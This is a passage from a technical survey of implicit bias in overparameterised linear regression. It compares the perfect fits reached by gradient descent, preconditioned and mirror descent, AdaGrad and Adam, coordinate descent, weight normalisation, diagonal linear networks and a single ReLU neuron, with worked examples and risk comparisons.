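where the sums run over the weak features and q is the same dual exponent as before. At q = 2 this is R_k, and their conditions then match the known necessary and sufficient ones. The signal in the weak features must still vanish.

For Gaussian features of equal variance and a sparse w*, the smallest ℓ_1 fit has an excess risk of about σ^2/log(d/n). *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) proves this rate, first proved in 2022, with a new argument from high-dimensional geometry. Overfitting is benign here, in a setting where w+ tends to predict zero, but the excess risk falls slowly. With a thousand times as many features as examples, it is still about 0.14σ^2.

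Barzilai and Shamir show that this result depends on the Gaussian assumption. In their counterexample, each weak feature is s or -s with equal probability, and there are so many weak features that every pattern of signs over the n examples almost certainly occurs. The smallest ℓ_1 norm that fits the residuals is then 1/s times the largest residual, so a single outlying label can determine the strong weight. For a suitable noise distribution and w* = 0, the excess risk is at least σ^2 log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. The construction needs more than 2n·2^n features. For 100 examples, that is over 10^32, and the lower bound on the excess risk is about 0.5σ^2.

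## Solvers that reach other perfect fits

Gradient descent from zero ends at w+ because its updates stay in the row space. Many common solvers leave the row space and end at a different perfect fit, even from a zero start. In the running example with y = (1, 1), every perfect fit has the form (a, a, 1 - a), and the solver determines a:

| Solver | Quantity minimised among perfect fits | Weights |
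|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | sum of squares | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
| Diagonal linear network started near zero | sum of absolute values | (0, 0, 1) |
| AdaGrad or Adam from zero | largest absolute value | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Gradient descent preconditioned with diag(1, 1, 4) | w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2/4 | (1/9, 1/9, 8/9) |

The weights in the second row are a limit, which the network approaches as its starting values shrink.

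### Preconditioned gradient descent

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a fixed positive definite matrix P, usually to speed up convergence:

w_(t+1) = w_t - η P X^T (X w_t - y).

When gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner P starts from zero, every iterate has the form P X^T a for some vector a. Exactly one perfect fit has that form, P X^T (X P X^T)^-1 y, so it is the limit. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad et al., 2020) derives this limit and shows that it minimises w^T P^-1 w among all perfect fits. With P = diag(1, 1, 4), the first update in the example is η(1, 1, 8). All later updates are multiples of this vector, so the limit is (1, 1, 8)/9.

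Diagonal preconditioning is equivalent to a change of units. Preconditioning with diag(1, 1, 4) is the same as running gradient descent on data whose third column is twice as large. The tenfold change of units in the first section corresponds to P = diag(1, 1, 100), which gives the solution (1, 1, 200)/201 in the original units.

Some preconditioners change the path of the iterates but not their limit. If P maps the row space to itself, the iterates stay in that space and still converge to w+. Oravkin and Rebeschini point out that this happens when P is the inverse of X^T X/n + λI, the natural estimate of the feature covariance from the training data. Vaswani and colleagues show the same for the full-matrix versions of AdaGrad and Adam, which build their preconditioners from past gradients.

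Vaswani and colleagues also prove that every perfect fit minimises some quadratic norm. For example, the weights (1, 1, 0) minimise w^T M w for the matrix M with rows (3/2, -1/2, 1), (-1/2, 3/2, 1) and (1, 1, 4), since on the line of perfect fits the expression equals 2(a - 1)^2 + 2. They use the solution to construct M. Knowing that a solver minimises some weighted norm is therefore informative only if we can work out the norm before running the solver.

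### Mirror descent

Mirror descent replaces the fixed matrix with a nonlinear change of variables. It uses a strongly convex function ψ of the weights, called the potential, and applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of w:

∇ψ(w_(t+1)) = ∇ψ(w_t) - η ∇L(w_t).

The potential ||w||^2/2 gives ordinary gradient descent, and w^T P^-1 w/2 gives preconditioned gradient descent. Each potential defines its own measure of distance, the Bregman divergence

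D(w, w_0) = ψ(w) - ψ(w_0) - ∇ψ(w_0) · (w - w_0).

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if mirror descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one with the smallest divergence D(w, w_0) from the starting point w_0, whatever the step sizes. The total change ∇ψ(w) - ∇ψ(w_0) is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in the row space, which is the condition for w to minimise D(w, w_0) among the perfect fits. If the solver starts at the minimum of ψ, the limit is the perfect fit with the smallest ψ. Azizan and Hassibi's *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) extends the result to updates on one random example at a time.

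For positive weights, the potential Σ (w_i log w_i - w_i) has a gradient with entries log w_i, so each step multiplies the weights by positive factors. The potential is smallest at (1, 1, 1). If the solver starts there, the example's weights always have the form (s, s, s^2), and the perfect fit of that form is (0.618, 0.618, 0.382). If it starts at (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001), it ends at about (0.010, 0.010, 0.990), close to the sparse solution.

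Gunasekar and colleagues show that, when mirror descent starts from the minimum of ψ, adding momentum to ∇ψ(w) leaves the endpoint unchanged, but adding it to w can change the endpoint. Natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian of ψ at the current weights, follows mirror descent for infinitely small steps. With finite steps and a non-quadratic ψ, its endpoint depends on the step size.

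### Nonlinear functions of the gradient

Another family of solvers transforms the gradient rather than the weights, using the update w_(t+1) = w_t - η ∇K(∇L(w_t)) for some convex function K. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) analyse this family in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*. It includes gradient clipping, which shortens long gradients, and normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by roughly its length. These two change only the length of the step, so the step stays in the row space. Ghane and colleagues prove that both methods converge geometrically to the same perfect fit as gradient descent, even with random batches.

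By contrast, transforming each gradient entry separately can make the solution depend on the step size η. In one example, the single equation is w_1 + 2w_2 = 0 and the weights start at (1, 1). The update uses the gradient plus a soft-thresholded copy of it, in which each entry is moved 1 closer to zero, or set to zero if its absolute value is below 1. For η between 5/54 and 7/54, the weights converge to (2 + 2η, -1 - η)/5. Gradient descent reaches (2, -1)/5 at every step size for which it converges. Both methods reach zero training loss, so the effect of η is visible only in the weights.

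Ghane and colleagues bound the distance between the two endpoints by a constant times the distance from the start to gradient descent's endpoint. A run that starts close to gradient descent's solution therefore also ends close to it.

### Adaptive methods

In its usual form, AdaGrad divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of the sum of that entry's past squares. RMSProp and Adam replace the sum with a running average, and Adam adds momentum. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) found that if X sign(X^T y) is a multiple of y, then all three methods, started from zero, converge to a multiple of sign(X^T y). Here sign replaces each entry by 1, 0 or -1.

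In the example with y = (1, 1), X^T y is (1, 1, 2), its signs are (1, 1, 1), and X maps these signs to (2, 2) = 2y. The first gradient is -(1, 1, 2), and dividing each entry by its size makes the step a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Later gradients are also multiples of (1, 1, 2), so the weights stay equal and converge to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). For y = (1, 2), the signs are the same, but (2, 2) is not a multiple of y, so the lemma does not apply.

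Whenever the lemma applies, the endpoint has the smallest maximum absolute weight of any perfect fit. Every perfect fit satisfies (X^T y) · w = ||y||^2, and the left side is at most the largest absolute entry of w times the sum of the absolute entries of X^T y. The endpoint reaches this bound because its weights have equal magnitude and the same signs as the entries of X^T y.

Wilson and colleagues used the lemma to construct a classification problem where the adaptive solution fails. The labels are 1 or -1, with 1 slightly more common. The first feature equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has features that are zero for all other examples. An example has one such feature if its label is 1 and five if its label is -1.

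Suppose there are 60 positive and 40 negative examples. The entries of X^T y are 100 for the first feature, 20 for each constant feature and 1 or -1 for the others. The adaptive methods discard these magnitudes and give every feature a weight of 1/4 or -1/4. A new example shares only the first three features with the training set, so the prediction is 3/4 for a positive example and 1/4 for a negative one. Both are above zero, so the classifier labels every new example as positive. The minimum-norm solution gives the first feature a weight of 0.97 and each constant feature 0.013. It predicts 0.99 and -0.94, so it makes no errors.

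The construction relies on a single informative feature. If the true weights were all the same size, the adaptive solution would do well. Wilson and colleagues also trained neural networks on four tasks, and the adaptive methods did worse than SGD on new data in all four. Those 2017 experiments do not isolate the effect of which perfect fit each method reaches.

### Updating one weight at a time

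Randomised coordinate descent, also called randomised Gauss-Seidel, draws one column of X at a time and sets the corresponding weight to the value that minimises the loss. *Convergence Properties of the Randomized Extended Gauss-Seidel and Kaczmarz Methods* (Ma, Needell and Ramdas, 2015) shows that the method's predictions converge to the labels but its weights do not converge to w+.

In the example with y = (1, 1), the solver draws the third column half the time, because its squared norm is 2 and the other two columns each have squared norm 1. If it draws the third column first, it reaches (0, 0, 1) and stops. With probability 1/6, it updates only the first two weights and stops at (1, 1, 0). In the remaining third of runs, it ends between these two solutions. Each update to the third weight changes it by half a residual, so its final value is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two.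 The third weight of the minimum-norm solution is 2/3, so no run that stops reaches that solution.

Ma and colleagues fix this with a second vector z, much as extended Kaczmarz corrects the labels. At each step, the solver also adds the coordinate update to z, then removes the component of z along a random row. The vector z converges to the null-space part of the weights, and w - z converges geometrically to w+. If the first draw leads to (0, 0, 1) and the rows then alternate, w - z takes the values (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4, 3/4) and (3/8, 1/4, 5/8), as in Kaczmarz's method.

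Coordinate descent that always updates the weight with the largest gradient entry is steepest descent with respect to the ℓ_1 norm, the sum of absolute values. In this example, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ_1 norm. Gunasekar and colleagues show that steepest descent does not always find the perfect fit with the smallest norm. With the ℓ_p norm for p = 4/3, the endpoint depends on the step size, and it differs from the smallest-norm fit even as the steps shrink to zero.

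### Weight normalisation

Weight normalisation writes the weights as a scale g times a unit vector, w = g v/||v||, and trains g and v separately. *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization* (Wu, Dobriban and colleagues, 2019) analyses it for infinitely small steps, with the step size for g set to c times the step size for v. The null-space part of the unit vector is then proportional to exp(-g^2/(2c)), so it shrinks when the scale grows. Under gradient descent on w, the null-space part of the weights never changes.

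Wu and colleagues conclude that if weight normalisation's scale g starts below ||w+||, it ends closer to w+ than gradient descent does. But they give gradient descent the null-space component of a starting point with norm ||w+||. If both methods started from the same shorter vector, gradient descent's null-space component would be smaller, and which method ended closer to w+ would depend on c.

The single equation w_1 = 1 with two weights has the minimum-norm solution w+ = (1, 0). Starting from (0, 0.1), gradient descent ends at (1, 0.1), while weight normalisation ends at about (1, 0.59) for c = 1 and (1, 0.007) for c = 0.1. Starting from (3, 1), where the norm has to fall, gradient descent ends at (1, 1) and weight normalisation with c = 1 ends at about (1, 2.6). In these examples, weight normalisation ends closest to w+ when the scale starts small and changes slowly (small c).

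### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each weight is written as a difference of squares, w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2, and the solver runs gradient descent on u and v. If all u_i and v_i start at √α, the weights start at zero, and α measures the scale of the initialisation.

The gradient with respect to u_i contains the factor u_i, so a parameter grows at a rate proportional to its own size. For infinitely small steps, this gives

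w_i = α (exp(r_i) - exp(-r_i)),

where r is a vector in the row space. In the example with y = (1, 1), r has the form (q, q, 2q). The third weight is about α e^(2q), which reaches 1 when e^q = 1/√α. The other two are then only about α e^q = √α. As α goes to zero, the limit is (0, 0, 1).

Training the network is equivalent to mirror descent with a potential that depends on α. For large α the potential behaves like the sum of squares of the coefficients, and for small α like the sum of their absolute values. Earlier work had shown that the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values as α goes to zero, but not how fast. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the distance to that fit when it is unique. The distance shrinks like α^(1-ρ), where ρ is a constant between 0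 and 1 that depends on X and y.

When the weights move from the sparse solution along a null-space direction, those that were zero add to the sum of absolute values, and the nonzero ones may reduce it. The largest possible ratio of reduction to addition is ρ. In the example, moving by (a, a, -a) adds 2a and subtracts a, so ρ = 1/2. For α = 0.0001, Matt and Stöger's upper bound on the sum of absolute errors is 0.030, and the actual value is 0.02985.

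Deeper networks behave differently. With w_i = u_i^3 - v_i^3, or any higher power, the distance shrinks in proportion to α itself. The first weight in the example, which should be zero, ends at:

| Starting scale α | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.327 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.00067 |

With α = 1, both networks end close to w+, where this weight is 1/3.

The difference matters most with noisy labels, where Matt and Stöger found in simulations that ρ was very close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, halving the distance to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values would require an α about 10^30 times smaller. A network with squares therefore stays well away from that solution at any practical starting scale, though networks with higher powers came closer.

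Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, match each starting scale to a value of p for which the network behaves roughly like the smallest-ℓ_p fit. They also study how the norms of such fits change with the sample size n when the features are isotropic Gaussian. Once the signal dominates, the ℓ_r norm levels off if r exceeds 2(p - 1) and may keep growing otherwise. For p = 1.9, the ℓ_1.9 norm levels off while the ℓ_1 norm of the same weights grows like n^0.44.

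### Which perfect fit predicts best

The answer depends on the true weights. In the example with exact labels and uncorrelated features of variance 1, the excess risk is:

| Perfect fit | w* = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | w* = (0, 0, 1) | w* = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1/9, 1/9, 8/9) | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

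A useful comparison has to average over plausible values of w*. If w* favours no direction and the features have equal variance, w+ is the natural choice. With unequal variances, the best choice also depends on label noise. Amari and co-authors, whose 2020 work Oravkin and Rebeschini build on, showed that among preconditioned runs from zero, P = Σ^-1 gives the lowest prediction variance. This preconditioner puts the noise into weights on low-variance features, where it affects predictions least, but it also puts more of the signal there.

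Oravkin and Rebeschini find the best compromise among perfect fits that depend linearly on the labels and do not use w* or the noise itself. For a w* that favours no direction, their formula amounts to

w_R + Σ^-1 X^T (X Σ^-1 X^T)^-1 (y - X w_R),

where w_R is the ridge solution with the tuned penalty dσ^2/r^2. The first term is the best estimate one could make without having to fit the data exactly. The second fits the remaining residuals in the way that changes predictions on new data least. Gradient descent preconditioned with Σ^-1 reaches this solution if it starts at w_R instead of zero.

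Suppose the third feature in the example has variance 4, the others have variance 1, and the tuned penalty is 1. The ridge solution is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and the best perfect fit is (5/12, 5/12, 7/12). The first two entries are 1/3 in the minimum-norm solution and 2/3 in the solution reached by starting from zero and preconditioning with Σ^-1. The best perfect fit approaches w+ as the noise goes to zero and the lowest-variance solution as the signal goes to zero.

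The differences in excess risk can be arbitrarily large. Let d = 2n, let half the features have variance 1 and half 0.0001, and set r^2 = σ^2 = 1. For large n, w+ has an excess risk of about 50, while a run preconditioned with Σ^-1 and started from zero has 1.25. w+ does badly because there are exactly as many strong features as examples, which puts it near the double descent peak, and the weak features are too weak to absorb the noise. If the variances are instead 10,000 and 1, w+ has an excess risk of about 100 and the preconditioned run about 2,500. In both cases, the optimal fit is at least as good as the better of the two. In the first case, however, predicting zero has an excess risk of only 0.5, so no perfect fit is worth using at this noise level.

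The formula requires Σ, and using the obvious estimate from the training data gives w+ again. Oravkin and Rebeschini instead estimated Σ with the graphical lasso, which assumes that most entries of Σ^-1 are zero, and chose the signal-to-noise ratio by cross-validation. In their simulations the result was almost as good as with the true Σ. The covariances in the two cases above are diagonal, which suits this assumption well. Vaswani and colleagues tried to choose P by minimising an upper bound on the risk. With noisy labels, this improved the bound but not the predictions.

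### Matching a sparse truth or absorbing the noise

Even when most true weights are zero, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute values can predict worse than the minimum-norm solution, because it fits the noise with few features. Let w* = (0, 0, 1) in the example and let the labels be (1 + e, 1 - e) for some error e between 0 and 1. The smallest absolute sum gives (2e, 0, 1 - e), with an excess risk of 5e^2. The minimum-norm solution is (1/3 + e, 1/3 - e, 2/3), with an excess risk of 1/3 + 2e^2. It doesn't recover w* even when e = 0, but it spreads the noise over more features, so its excess risk is lower once e exceeds 1/3. At e = 0.5 the excess risks are 1.25 for the smallest absolute sum and 0.83 for the minimum-norm solution.

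Varma and Hassibi calculate this trade-off for large random problems with Gaussian features. They derive a lower bound on the error of any perfect fit that minimises a sum of convex functions of the individual weights. Under a log-concavity condition, they also construct the potential that attains this bound.

In one of their cases, 30% of the true weights are nonzero and Gaussian, the features have equal variance, and the total signal has size 1. At a noise level of σ = 0.3, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights beats w+ for some ratios of n to d. At σ = 0.7, it is much worse than w+, which is very close to the lower bound. The optimal potential looks like a smoothed absolute value and approaches the square as the noise grows.

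The same happens when every true weight is 1 or -1, a case that suits the ℓ_∞ norm (the largest absolute entry). Without noise, minimising this norm recovers w* exactly once n exceeds about d/2. At σ = 0.3, the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ_∞ norm already does worse than both w+ and the one with the smallest ℓ_3 norm.

For Gaussian true weights and unequal variances, the optimal potential is a weighted sum of squares, in which the squared weight of a feature with variance λ_i is multiplied by λ_i / (λ_i + h), where h = σ^2/(1 - n/d). With little noise, all these coefficients are close to 1, so the solution is close to w+. With more noise, weights on low-variance features are penalised less, so the solution uses them to fit the noise. With variances of 4 and 0.1 and d = 2n, the high-variance feature's coefficient is 2.7 times the low-variance feature's at σ = 0.3 and 8.7 times at σ = 0.7.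 In Varma and Hassibi's calculations, w+ is close to optimal at the lower noise level and clearly worse at the higher one.

Mirror descent can use such a potential if the potential's derivative is invertible. Varma and Hassibi cite earlier work by Hassibi and other co-authors, who trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with several potentials. The ℓ_10 norm gave the best test accuracy, ahead of ordinary SGD, and the ℓ_1 norm did worse than SGD. The linear theory does not explain this ranking. Varma and Hassibi suggest tuning the potential like any other training setting.

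### A single ReLU neuron

A single ReLU neuron, which predicts max(0, w · x), is the simplest neural network that is not linear in its weights. It can fit positive labels exactly, but its best prediction for a negative label is zero. The natural counterpart of w+ is the smallest w that fits all positive labels and has w · x_i ≤ 0 for every example with a negative label.

With a ReLU activation, an example whose w · x_i is negative contributes nothing to the gradient. The updates are still combinations of training inputs, but the set of contributing examples changes during training. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study this for very high-dimensional random features, where the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. If the initial weights are small, lie in the row space and make every example active, the examples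 with negative labels soon become permanently inactive, and gradient descent continues as linear regression on the examples with positive labels.

Lai and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(m/A) from the smallest solution, where m is the number of negative examples and A is the total variance of the features. Two perpendicular inputs x_1 and x_2 of squared length A, with labels 1 and -1, illustrate why. With a step size of 1/A and a start very near zero, the first step leads to about (x_1 - x_2)/A. The neuron now outputs 1 and 0, which is the best possible, so training stops. The smallest solution is x_1/A, without the x_2 part. Gradient descent would have reached it with infinitely small steps, because the update along x_2 would have stopped as soon as the prediction for x_2 reached zero. The theorem requires a step size of order 1/A, so, unlike in linear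 regression, the step size affects the endpoint.

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, because A is much larger than n in their setting. But the smallest solution is also short, with a norm of order √(k/A) for k positive examples. In the example with two inputs, the distance between the two solutions equals the norm of the smallest one. The distance is small relative to the weights only if few labels are negative, and if none are, the neuron reaches w+ exactly.

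A model with one positive and one negative neuron can fit labels of both signs, with each neuron fitting the labels of its own sign. The gap has the same form. The starting weights matter more than in linear regression. In the paper's simulations with random initial weights, positive examples that began inactive stayed inactive, and gradient descent ended at a local minimum that did not fit them.

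If the inputs are not assumed to be nearly perpendicular, much less can be guaranteed. Lai and colleagues cite a counterexample by Vardi and Shamir, with three examples and three features, which shows that a single neuron's endpoint cannot in general be described as the minimiser of some fixed function of the weights. If the neuron reaches a global minimum, though, that minimum is still at most twice as far from its starting point as the nearest one.
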